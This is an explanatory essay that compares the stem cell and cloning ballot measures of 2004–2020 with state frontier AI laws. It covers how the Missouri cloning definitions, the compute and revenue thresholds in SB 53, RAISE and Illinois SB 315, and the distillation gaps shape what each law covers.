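# State ballot fights over cloning and stem cells, and what they suggest for state AI regulation

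## Stem cells, cloning, ballot measures and state AI law: the background

Between 2004 and 2020, voters in four states decided five ballot measures on human embryonic stem cell research, which uses cells taken from embryos a few days old. California voted twice, and Missouri, New Jersey and Michigan voted once each. Some measures offered public money for the research, and others protected it in a state constitution. Much of the campaigning was about cloning, because one way of obtaining the cells begins with the same procedure used to clone Dolly the sheep. Congress neither banned nor protected the research during this period.

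State legislatures now make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) under similar conditions. Congress has passed no general AI statute, several states have passed their own, and the White House has set out to challenge state laws in court. The stem cell votes provide a finished record of how states handled an earlier contested technology that the federal government left to them. Understanding that record requires a little biology, some federal budget history and some knowledge of how a question gets onto a ballot.

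### Embryonic stem cells

Four to six days after fertilization, a human embryo is a blastocyst, a hollow, microscopic ball of roughly 150 cells. Its outer layer goes on to form the placenta. Inside is a clump of 10 to 20 cells, according to EuroStemCell's *Embryonic stem cells*. This clump, called the inner cell mass, develops into the body. Its cells have not yet specialized and can still give rise to nerve, muscle, blood or any other tissue. Embryonic stem cells are inner cell mass cells that have been removed from the embryo and kept dividing in a dish.

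*Stem Cell Basics*, a guide from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, describes how laboratories make a stem cell line. A researcher moves the inner cell mass into a plastic dish of nutrient broth, typically coated with mouse cells that give the human cells something to stick to. If the cells survive and crowd the dish, the researcher divides them among fresh dishes, repeatedly for months. Cells that have multiplied for at least six months without specializing, and that look genetically normal, count as a stem cell line. Laboratories can freeze a line, ship it to colleagues and keep growing it for years.

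Removing the inner cell mass to derive a stem cell line destroys the embryo. People who believe that an embryo has the moral standing of a person think no medical benefit can justify that. But the line survives after the embryo is destroyed, so a scientist can spend a career studying embryonic stem cells that someone else derived without ever destroying an embryo. Federal policy came to depend on the distinction between deriving a line and using one.

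Most of the embryos came from fertility clinics, where in vitro fertilization often produces more embryos than a couple will use. In April 2004 more than 200 members of the House of Representatives wrote to President George W. Bush that an estimated 400,000 embryos were frozen and would probably be destroyed unless couples donated them. The letter appears in *Stem Cell Research*, a 2013 history of federal policy by the Congressional Research Service. A University of Wisconsin group had derived the first stem cell lines from human blastocysts in 1998, with private money from the Geron Corporation, and researchers hoped to grow replacement tissue for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal cord injury.

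An alternative to embryonic stem cells emerged partway through the series of ballot measures. In November 2007, the month of New Jersey's vote, two groups announced that they had turned human skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. Some opponents of embryo research declared the debate over. Many scientists replied that nobody yet knew whether these induced pluripotent stem cells matched embryonic ones, and that the viruses used to insert the genes could cause cancer.

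### Cloning for a birth and cloning for cells

In these campaigns, "cloning" referred to somatic cell nuclear transfer, or SCNT. A somatic cell is an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, and its nucleus holds almost all of its genes. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) describes the procedure. A technician removes the chromosomes from an unfertilized egg and inserts the nucleus of a body cell. Electric pulses or chemicals then prompt the egg to divide, much as it would after fertilization. Sometimes it develops into a blastocyst. The blastocyst has the genes of the person who donated the body cell, except for a few in the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, which come from the egg.

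Up to that stage, the procedure is the same for reproductive and research cloning. In reproductive cloning, someone transfers the blastocyst to a uterus in the hope of a birth. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly put new nuclei into 277 sheep eggs, transferred the 29 embryos that developed and got one lamb. In research cloning, the researcher opens the blastocyst, removes the inner cell mass and grows a stem cell line; nothing enters a uterus. Supporters often called this therapeutic cloning because its main aim was to treat patients. Tissue grown from a patient's own genes should largely avoid rejection by the immune system. Researchers also wanted lines from people with inherited diseases, to watch a faulty gene at work in human cells.

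Expert bodies agreed on banning human reproductive cloning but disagreed about research cloning. The National Research Council panel supported a reproductive ban and wanted SCNT for stem cells to remain legal. Later in 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised Bush, unanimously backed a reproductive ban and voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*, a report of July 2006, records the arguments on each side. People who wanted to ban the procedure outright said that research cloning would inevitably lead to the birth of a cloned child. Their critics said that a total ban would deprive patients of treatments.

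Nobody had made research cloning work in humans when the first votes took place. In February 2004 Hwang Woo Suk's group at Seoul National University announced stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in May 2005 it announced eleven more lines, matched to patients. Californians voted between the two announcements, when the procedure seemed to have worked. By January 2006 the university had found that both results were fabricated, so when Missourians voted that November, there was no known success in humans. Researchers have since succeeded. In *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells…*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) report making human lines from frozen eggs and umbilical cord blood cells.

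### What Washington would not pay for

Since 1996 Congress has attached a rider called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to the annual law that funds the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. The rider, named after Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, bars the department from using that money to create human embryos for research or to fund research that destroys them. Its definition of an embryo expressly includes one made by cloning.

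The rider became law two years before scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, so officials had to decide whether it covered them. In January 1999 the department's general counsel, Harriet Rabb, concluded that it did not, because a stem cell cannot develop into a human being and so is not an embryo. Under her reading, federal money could pay for research on a stem cell line but not for deriving one. President Bill Clinton's administration issued guidelines on that basis in August 2000 but left office before awarding any grants.

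Bush kept the distinction and added a cutoff date of August 9, 2001. In a televised address that day, he allowed federal funding only for lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made." He said there were more than 60 such lines (Bush, 2001, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). NIH's registry at first listed 78, but many turned out to be unavailable or unfit for research. According to the Congressional Research Service, 21 were usable, all made with the methods of the 1990s. Congress passed a bill to lift the limit in 2006, and Bush vetoed it, his first veto as president.

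President Barack Obama ended the policy on March 9, 2009, with *Executive Order 13505* (Obama, 2009), which gave the 2001 statement no further effect. By January 2013 the registry held 200 lines. The rider stayed in force, however, and federal money still cannot pay for deriving a new line. Bills to write Obama's policy into statute failed, so a later administration could still reverse it. In January 2026 NIH (2026) stopped reviewing new lines while it asked the public whether research still needed embryonic cells. Scientists could keep using the 503 lines it had already approved. Three months later Wicker, by then a senator, and other members of Congress asked the agency to end such research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026).

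The federal government restricted funding for embryonic stem cell and cloning research but did not make the research a crime. A scientist who violates a funding condition can lose a grant, while one who violates a ban can be prosecuted. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2006 that no federal law prohibited all cloning research. Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, had openly tried to clone human embryos for their cells in 2001, and Harvard researchers received final approval from their institution for similar experiments in 2006. The funding restrictions still had a large effect because the field depended on federal grants. Laboratories that wanted to study newer stem cell lines had to build duplicate facilities to keep those cells away from federally funded equipment.

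Federal policy therefore left states free to supply the missing money or to enact the ban that Congress had not. In October 2006 Stateline, a news service of the Pew Charitable Trusts, counted six states that had guaranteed the legality of embryonic stem cell research and committed money to it. California had pledged $3 billion, and the other five between $5.5 million and $20 million each. Stateline also counted 27 states with laws restricting the research, including South Dakota, which banned it entirely.

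### How a question reaches the ballot

Most state policy on stem cells came from legislatures. The measures that went to voters reached the ballot by one of two routes, and the route affects who controls the text.

An initiative lets citizens draft a law and put it to a statewide vote if they collect enough valid signatures from voters. An initiated statute has the same rank as an ordinary law, while an initiated constitutional amendment changes the state constitution, so the legislature cannot undo it by passing a bill. Eighteen states allow citizens to propose amendments, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 2, Stem Cell Research Initiative (2006)*. In Missouri, the sponsor of an amendment needs signatures equal to 8% of the last vote for governor in each of two-thirds of the congressional districts, and then a simple majority at the polls.

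California has had ballot initiatives since 1911. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that sponsors have submitted 2,152 proposals to the state for an official title and summary. About 19% gathered enough signatures, and voters approved 35% of those that reached the ballot, so roughly one proposal in fifteen became law. A statute now needs 546,651 signatures within six months. Sponsors may withdraw a measure before the election, so they can offer to do so in negotiations with the legislature. In December 2025, OpenAI submitted a proposal on safety controls for companion chatbots.

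Legislators write the text of a referred measure and vote to put it on the ballot, so it needs no petition signatures. New Jersey has no statewide initiative, so its stem cell question could reach voters only this way.

A bond measure, which can take either route, authorizes the state to borrow by selling bonds to investors, spend the proceeds on a stated purpose and repay the debt with interest from future budgets. Many state constitutions require voters to approve large borrowing of this kind. Bonds suited stem cell research because they could fund ten years of grants without a new appropriation each year.

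### The five votes

The table gives the five statewide votes. The 2004 California figure comes from the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that reports on genetics and fertility, and the Missouri figure is the certified count reported by Ballotpedia.

| Vote | Type of measure | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2004 (Proposition 71) | Initiated constitutional amendment and statute, with bonds | Created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), a state research agency; established a right to conduct stem cell research; authorized $3 billion in bonds | Passed, 59% yes |
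| Missouri, November 2006 (Amendment 2) | Initiated constitutional amendment | Protected any stem cell research and treatment that federal law permits; banned "human cloning"; committed no state money to research | Passed, 51.2% yes |
| New Jersey, November 2007 (Public Question 2) | Bond measure referred by the legislature | Would have authorized $450 million in bonds for stem cell research | Failed, 47% yes |
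| Michigan, November 2008 (Proposal 2) | Initiated constitutional amendment | Allowed research on surplus embryos from fertility clinics; barred state and local rules that would obstruct it | Passed, 53% yes |
| California, November 2020 (Proposition 14) | Initiated statute, with bonds | Authorized a further $5.5 billion in bonds, mainly for CIRM | Passed, 51% yes |

The Missouri and Michigan measures protected stem cell research but did not fund it. Missouri legislators had repeatedly tried to criminalize the research, and one bill the year before the vote would have made taking part in it a felony. Voters approved both measures but rejected New Jersey's, which would only have provided funding.

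### State AI law at the end of 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted the main state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, after it passed the legislature in 2024, but signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state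 law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Many narrower state laws cover matters such as deepfakes and consumer protection; Newsom alone signed more than twenty AI bills in two years.

Congress had passed no general AI statute as of early December 2026. Klaus and colleagues describe a December 2025 executive order in which President Donald Trump set up legal challenges to state AI laws his administration considers too burdensome, while suggesting that child safety rules stay with the states. States are again acting where Congress has not, but the federal government has different leverage over the two fields. Embryo researchers depended on NIH grants, so Washington could slow their work by declining to fund it. The large AI companies raise their money from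 investors and customers, so a funding rider like Dickey-Wicker would barely affect them. A government has to regulate these companies to restrain them, and the federal government can free them from state rules only by overriding those rules.

### How far five votes can carry an argument

Missouri's case alone shows that voters can use an initiative to put stem cell research beyond the ordinary reach of a legislature that had tried to outlaw it. The record provides very little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Four of the five measures passed. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 28% to above 99%. That range includes California's long-run rate of 35% for initiatives on all subjects.

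The five votes were not a random sample. Sponsors chose states where they expected to win, and the table leaves out efforts that never reached a ballot. In 2006, advocates in Georgia and Kentucky were planning amendments modeled on Missouri's for 2008, but neither state voted on one. The five votes also influenced one another. Two concerned the same California agency, and the first four took place under Bush's funding limit, which ended eleven years before Californians voted again in 2020.

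Explanations of particular results deserve similar caution. Shortly before the election, a *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* poll found 64% of voters planning to vote yes on Amendment 2, but it passed by only 50,800 votes out of 2.1 million. About 25,400 Missourians changing sides would have defeated it, so almost anything in the campaign could seem decisive.

The hardest difference to allow for is that every stem cell measure in the table asked voters to protect or pay for research, while most state AI laws restrict companies. The sponsors of the stem cell measures, such as patients' groups and scientific institutions, stood to gain from the research. The industry would usually oppose a ballot measure to restrict AI, though OpenAI's chatbot proposal shows that a company may prefer to write the rules itself. Klaus and colleagues point out that voters in doubt tend to vote no. This tendency worked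 against researchers in the stem cell contests, but would help companies in a vote on restricting AI.

Nuclear power is the closer precedent for votes on restricting a technology. Klaus and colleagues list nuclear energy among the technologies that rarely came up in direct democracy, but they overlook 1976, when voters in seven states rejected initiatives to limit nuclear plants.

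## What the law calls cloning, and what it calls a covered AI system

Missouri's Amendment 2 of November 2006 made it a crime to "clone or attempt to clone a human being." Ten months later a group called Cures Without Cloning filed a constitutional amendment whose ban used the same eight words. The group wanted to ban somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT) for stem cells, which Amendment 2 protected, and its measure would have done so by defining those words differently.

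### Two meanings of one phrase

The Missouri Secretary of State's *Constitutional Amendment 2* (2006) defines cloning a human being as implanting in a uterus, or trying to implant, "anything other than the product of fertilization" of a woman's egg by a man's sperm, for the purpose of starting a pregnancy that could produce a fetus or a birth. A researcher who makes a cloned embryo in a dish and takes it apart for stem cells has implanted nothing, so the ban on cloning does not apply.

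The rival definition appears in *Cures Without Cloning v. Pund* (2008), a Missouri Court of Appeals case about the proposal's ballot summary. Under this definition, to clone is to "create or attempt to create a human embryo at any stage," starting with the single cell, "by means other than fertilization of a human egg by a human sperm." It doesn't require a uterus or any plan for a pregnancy, so a researcher who creates such an embryo in a dish has committed the crime before the egg first divides.

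The table applies a plain reading of each text to seven laboratory acts. The 2007 proposal kept the 2006 restrictions and added to them.

| Laboratory act | 2006 amendment | 2007 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Taking stem cells from a surplus fertility-clinic embryo | Legal within 14 days of the first cell division | Same |
| Fertilizing an egg solely to obtain stem cells | Crime | Crime |
| Making a blastocyst by SCNT and taking its stem cells | Legal within 14 days | Crime |
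| Studying a stem cell line that someone else made by SCNT | Legal | Probably legal, but perhaps not with public money |
| Prompting an unfertilized egg to develop without sperm | Legal | Crime if the result is an embryo |
| Splitting a fertilized embryo to make twins | Legal | Unclear |
| Transferring an SCNT embryo to a uterus to start a pregnancy | Crime | Crime |

Amendment 2 punishes cloning with up to 15 years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The 2007 proposal would apparently have extended that penalty to SCNT research, because its definition of cloning was to govern "all purposes" within the same article of the constitution. A Missouri biologist's work could have gone from constitutionally protected to criminal without any change to the wording of the ban. The proposal never reached voters.

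An earlier wording that summer, as the Progress Educational Trust reported, banned creating a "human organism" genetically almost identical to an existing one, and defined such an organism as an egg cell that receives "a complete set of 46 chromosomes." The Missouri Coalition for Lifesaving Cures, which sponsored Amendment 2, attacked the chromosome count in a press release that appeared as Medindia's *New Initiative Has Shocking Effect*. Its headline said the measure would make thousands of Missourians with abnormal chromosomes "not human." That was campaign rhetoric, but the count was a real drafting problem, because people with Down syndrome usually have 47 chromosomes. A court reading the ban literally might have found that it did not cover cloning one of them. The text filed in September did not include a chromosome count.

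### The argument over the word

Both camps knew which procedures Amendment 2 would allow and which it would ban. Student News Daily, a news site for schools, noted during the campaign that the camps disagreed only over what to call the procedures.

Opponents argued that cloning means making a genetic copy, and that SCNT has made one by the time the embryo exists. In their view, implanting or dissecting the embryo afterward doesn't change how it was made. First Things' *Missouri Cloning Language Corruption Continues* (2007), a post from a religious magazine, called the asexual creation of an embryo the scientifically accurate meaning of cloning and dismissed the implantation test as "junk biology." Lori Buffa, the pediatrician who chaired Cures Without Cloning, told Griffin (2007), in *New ballot initiative goes after form of stem cell research*, that the constitution allowed the method that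 had produced Dolly the sheep.

Supporters of Amendment 2 relied on the common understanding of "cloning." Mark Kirk, a biologist at the University of Missouri, told Missouri Digital News in 2006 that most people hear the word and expect a baby, whereas the research procedure ends with a dish of cells. The amendment banned cloning children, so voters who feared that could support it.

The opponents were more accurate about the biology. Amendment 2 itself lists SCNT beside fertilization as a way of producing a blastocyst, and a ban on implanting a cloned embryo presupposes that the embryo is already a clone. But the disputed phrase was "clone a human being," and biology cannot settle whether a blastocyst is a human being. The 2006 text was written as if it were not, and the 2007 text as if it were. Both definitions therefore gave voters an answer to a moral question in the form of a technical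 term. Opponents asked for a plainer ballot summary, which would have said that the measure banned reproductive cloning and allowed therapeutic cloning, but a court turned them down.

Critics could also fairly attack Amendment 2 for forbidding researchers to fertilize an egg solely for stem cell research while allowing them to make an embryo for the same purpose by SCNT. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015), a survey by a journal opposed to cloning research, objects to a similar rule in Massachusetts because it makes an embryo's moral standing depend on how it was created. Supporters could answer that SCNT, unlike fertilization, can produce cells matched to a patient. That is a reason to want the research, but it does not explain why one embryo deserves more protection than the other.

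### How other states drew the line

In 2015, The New Atlantis counted seven states that banned SCNT for both research and reproduction: Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. It counted ten that banned only reproductive cloning, including California, Illinois, Missouri and New Jersey.

The statutes in the two groups can look almost alike. South Dakota defines cloning as "human asexual reproduction" accomplished by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an emptied egg to produce a living organism at any stage of development. Iowa's 2007 law also begins with "human asexual reproduction," but it requires implantation in a uterus and expressly excludes SCNT for stem cells. Before that law, the Congressional Research Service's *State Laws on Human Cloning* had listed Iowa among four states that prohibited both kinds of cloning.

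Both of Missouri's definitions closely resemble laws in other states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Cloning prohibited* copies the 2006 text almost word for word, with "transfer to" in place of "implant in," and makes a violation a Class 1 felony. The Arizona Legislature's *Production of human embryo or human-animal hybrid* is broader than the Illinois law. It forbids making an embryo in the laboratory "by any means other than fertilization," much as the 2007 proposal did, but makes a violation only a misdemeanor.

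Connecticut's law sets its limit by stage of development. It prohibits growing a cloned embryo past the start of gastrulation, when the cells begin to sort themselves into the three layers that form the body. Applying this rule doesn't require determining whether anyone planned a pregnancy. Massachusetts banned "reproductive cloning" but didn't define the term. Virginia prohibited creating "a human being" by nuclear transfer. The New Atlantis counts Virginia's law as a clear ban on both reproductive and research cloning, while the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the law covered research. They disagreed about whether an embryo in a dish is a human being, a question that had also divided Missourians.

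A state can protect embryo research while banning research cloning, as Michigan does. Its 1998 law, which prohibits using SCNT "to produce a human embryo," stayed in effect after the state's 2008 amendment. A Michigan scientist may take stem cells from an embryo that a clinic would discard but may not create an embryo by cloning.

### Stem cells without embryos, and embryo models without eggs

Researchers first made induced pluripotent stem cells from mouse body cells in 2006 and from human body cells in 2007. The procedure uses no egg, creates no embryo and involves no uterus, so neither Missouri definition covers it.

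Amendment 2 also protects it, because the drafters defined "stem cell" broadly, as any cell that can keep dividing and give rise to specialized cells. They also mentioned "cell reprogramming techniques such as somatic cell nuclear transfer." "Cell reprogramming" was a euphemism for cloning in 2006, but a year later it fairly described the new method. The amendment's oversight rules are narrower. A laboratory needs an oversight committee only for research on cells from fertility-clinic embryos or SCNT, so one that works solely with induced cells does not. The drafters defined the protected category broadly enough to include future methods and the prohibited one narrowly, as one would expect from sponsors who wanted the research to go ahead.

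Embryo models are harder to classify. Stem cells put together under the right conditions can arrange themselves into something like an embryo. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* (2025) describes one type, the blastoid, which resembles a whole blastocyst, including its outer layer. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research recommended that such models receive a special scientific and ethical review, similar to the one for human embryos.

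Missouri's definition of a blastocyst requires cell division "caused either by fertilization or somatic cell nuclear transfer." Scientists assemble a blastoid from stem cells in a dish, so on the natural reading it falls outside the definition. A lawyer could argue that blastoids qualify because embryonic stem cells descend from a fertilized egg, but so does every cell in the body. On that reading, a cloned embryo would also be a product of fertilization, and the cloning ban would prohibit nothing. The 14-day limit would also become absurd, since it runs from the first cell division and most stem cell lines exceed it by months or years.

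If blastoids are not blastocysts, Missouri's 14-day limit and its ban on selling blastocysts do not apply to them. A laboratory needs an oversight committee if it makes blastoids from embryonic stem cells, but not if it uses induced stem cells. Work on blastoids still counts as stem cell research, so the amendment's non-obstruction clause would probably stop legislators from setting their own time limit. The implantation ban could still apply, because it covers "anything other than" a fertilized egg's product. Transferring a blastoid to a uterus would count as cloning if the intended pregnancy "could result" in a fetus.

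Under the 2007 proposal, the legality of an embryo model would have depended on whether it was a "human embryo," a term the proposal did not define. A researcher who improved a model until it behaved like an embryo might have committed a felony without being able to tell when the work became illegal.

Other states' laws would also differ on this point. FindLaw's *Michigan Compiled Laws, Chapter 333. Health § 333.16274* defines a human embryo as an egg cell capable of maturing into a complete human being, which appears to exclude anything made without an egg. South Dakota's law also requires an egg. The Arizona Legislature's *36-2311. Definitions* covers any "living organism of the species homo sapiens" in its first 56 days of development, so a court would have to decide whether an embryo model is an organism. Yet a blastoid grown from a person's skin cells would carry that person's genes,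 and could with some justification be called a clone. *Ethical, legal, regulatory, and policy issues concerning embryoids*, a 2023 literature review, lists ten articles that discuss whether embryo models are clones and what would follow if they were.

Some foreign laws define an embryo by how far it can develop. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* (2025) finds that Dutch and Australian law plausibly cover some embryo models. The Dutch test is the capacity to develop into a human being. The Australian test is the potential to reach the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about two weeks and marks the start of gastrulation. British law defines an embryo as "a live human embryo," and the paper considers it unclear whether that circular definition covers any models.

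### Who counts as a frontier developer

Arguments over state AI laws have so far been about numerical thresholds rather than the meaning of a word. Voters had an idea of what "human cloning" meant before any lawyer defined it, whereas "frontier model" is a technical term that the laws of California, New York and Illinois define by a numerical threshold.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many. Anyone who trains a frontier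 model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

A developer comes under the law by passing the computing threshold, and the revenue line determines how much it must do. Every frontier developer in California must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only those above the revenue line must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would therefore have only the lighter duties, however capable its model.

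New York's original RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) set the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but also required the model's computing to cost more than $100 million. It regulated only companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The replacement (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue threshold. It exempts New York's accredited colleges when they do academic research.

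Illinois later adopted the same two thresholds. They appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that they are in the enacted law. A company can work out its status in all three states with one calculation, but any gap in the definition is also the same in all three.

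### A distilled model and a system of many models

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher." The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. Training a student with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of the threshold, based on a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

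SB 53 does not expressly count the teacher model's training toward the student model's total. The statute counts the computing used for the original training run and for any modifications the developer makes "to a preceding foundation model." If the company cuts down its teacher and retrains what is left, it has arguably modified a preceding model, and the earlier computing counts. If it trains a new network on the teacher's outputs, the count probably starts again from zero. Two equally capable students could therefore have different legal status depending on whether the developer started with an existing model or a new network.

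New York's legislators had anticipated this. The original RAISE Act also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its own computing cost more than $5 million. But the law applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on frontier models, so a newcomer that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had no duties. Large companies would have had to write safety protocols for their distilled models too. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) records that the replacement dropped the clause.

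As a result, a company could now train a very large model, keep it in-house and sell only a distilled model. It would still be a frontier developer and, if large, would have to assess the risks of using the bigger model internally. But it could argue that the distilled model is not a frontier model and needs no transparency report. The state's best reply would be that the distilled model is a "substantially modified version" of the bigger one, but none of the three laws defines that phrase.

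It is unclear how SB 53's training threshold applies to a system built from several models. If five models, each trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, divide a task among themselves, their combined training of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations exceeds the threshold, but each model is well below it. SB 53 gives some support for adding them up, since it defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system." But the rest of the definition refers to "the original training run" of a foundation model, in the singular, which suggests counting each model separately. Neither reading counts the computing power used to run the models, even if the system's ability comes from thousands of copies working at once.

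Responsibility is clearer when a company combines models made by other companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's law as excluding businesses that only use, host or build on models they did not develop. The developer of a frontier model in such a system keeps its own duties, but the company that combined the models has none under these laws. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert," which might cover companies that deliberately split one training run among themselves.

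California's legislators knowingly accepted at least part of this gap. In SB 53 they say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they also find that these companies' models may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and need further legislation.

### Technique, purpose and effect

South Dakota's cloning law and the AI computing threshold both define what they regulate by technique. People can usually tell in advance whether they are covered, which matters when a mistake means prison or a million-dollar fine. But people can avoid such a law by using a different technique to get the same result. California's 1997 cloning law mentioned only human eggs, and legislators had to amend it in 2002 to include animal eggs. Embryo models and distillation pose the same problem on a larger scale. A technique test also covers harmless work, such as a huge training run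 that produces a mediocre model, or SCNT that stays in a dish, if the only concern is cloned children.

Missouri's 2006 definition of cloning adds the purpose of starting a pregnancy. This lets the law treat research and reproductive uses of the same procedure differently, but it leaves a cloned embryo legal until someone tries to implant it. People who expected research cloning to lead to cloned births thought that was too late. Prosecutors must also prove what the accused intended. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, similarly based its duties on use, covering systems that help decide matters such as hiring or loans. This approach suits general-purpose models poorly because their developers do not choose most of their uses. The frontier laws also include a small purpose test, requiring a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output." A system built only to design proteins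 could fall outside these laws no matter how much computing it took or how dangerous its designs were.

A definition based on effect comes closest to what legislators care about, but effect is the hardest to establish beforehand. The conclusive test of whether a human embryo model can become a baby is to put it in a uterus, which Missouri forbids. AI developers can at least test a finished model for dangerous abilities, but they don't know before training what it will be able to do. SB 53 requires the state, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether developers can determine before training if the definitions apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favor counting the computing operations used in training over measuring ability.

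The three AI laws consider a model's effects only after it meets the computing test. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Large developers must set their own thresholds for which abilities could create that risk. If a distilled model below the computing cutoff caused the same harm, its maker would have no duty to report the harm. California encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their models below the cutoff.

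A technique test therefore needs regular revision, and the states differ in who may revise it. California's 2002 cloning law let the health department update by regulation which procedures count. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must review the AI definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes to the Legislature. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general make adjustments by regulation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to meet opponents' concerns removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York's new AI office may write rules to implement the state's law and, from 2028, must report any updates it recommends, but the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute. Either state's legislature can change the number with an ordinary bill, but Missouri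 put its definition of a blastocyst in its constitution, so extending it to embryo models would take another statewide vote.

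## Who writes the words that voters read

A voter in a polling booth sees a short official summary of an initiative rather than its text. Voters read in the 91-word summary of Missouri's Amendment 2 that the measure would "ban human cloning or attempted cloning." The summary omitted the definition in the text that limited the ban to putting an embryo in a uterus.

### Drafting a summary and challenging it

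The sponsor of an initiative writes its text and may define the terms, but a state official writes the summary. In Missouri, the secretary of state must write it as a question of no more than 100 words that is "neither intentionally argumentative nor likely to create prejudice" for or against the measure. The summary and a separate note on public costs make up the official ballot title. The summary must be on every page of the petition before anyone collects signatures.

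Any citizen can challenge a summary in the Cole County circuit court on the ground that it is "insufficient or unfair." In *Missourians Against Human Cloning v. Carnahan* (2006), the Missouri Court of Appeals took "insufficient" to mean inadequate and "unfair" to mean marked by "injustice, partiality, or deception." A challenger who merely offers a clearer summary will lose, because the official wording has to be fair but need not be the best available.

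In California, the attorney general writes a measure's title and summary. Petitions must carry both, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). The summary ends with an estimate of the measure's cost to state and local government.

### The challenge to "ban human cloning"

Missouri's secretary of state, Robin Carnahan, certified the summary of Amendment 2 on November 14, 2005. Missourians Against Human Cloning, a coalition opposed to the measure, sued over the summary's phrase about cloning. It argued that the measure allowed human cloning because it protected SCNT for research, and that people who opposed all cloning might vote yes by mistake. It wanted the summary to add that the measure would "allow human cloning for biomedical research."

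On March 28, 2006, the Court of Appeals upheld the summary, with one of three judges dissenting in part. The coalition had conceded that the summary was consistent with the text. Amendment 2 defined human cloning and banned what it defined, so the majority considered the summary accurate. Under that definition, adding that the measure allowed human cloning would itself have misled voters. The judges declined "to choose between the two definitions" because that would have drawn them toward the merits of the measure. They acknowledged that a text might someday be so absurd that a plain summary would deceive voters.

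The ruling favors whoever drafts a measure. A sponsor can define a familiar word narrowly, and a summary that repeats the word without the definition will survive a court challenge. Judge James Smart pointed out in his partial dissent in *Missourians Against Human Cloning v. Carnahan* that if opponents of SCNT had sponsored a measure protecting only research on adult stem cells, its summary could have had the same wording.

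Smart mainly objected that voters would see the phrase "human cloning" without its definition at a time when politicians used it in opposite senses. Two bills then before the U.S. Senate would both have banned "human cloning," but one would have outlawed SCNT for research and the other would have protected it. Robert Finn, a Catholic bishop, testified at the trial that about 850,000 Catholics lived in Missouri and that their church opposed human cloning of every kind. Finn said that if he had read only the summary, he would have voted for the amendment, which he opposed. William Neaves, who helped draft Amendment 2, testified that one of its purposes was to stop legislators from criminalizing research with SCNT. The summary used the word "cures" three times and did not mention SCNT or embryos. Carnahan had taken the wording directly from the sponsors' proposal.

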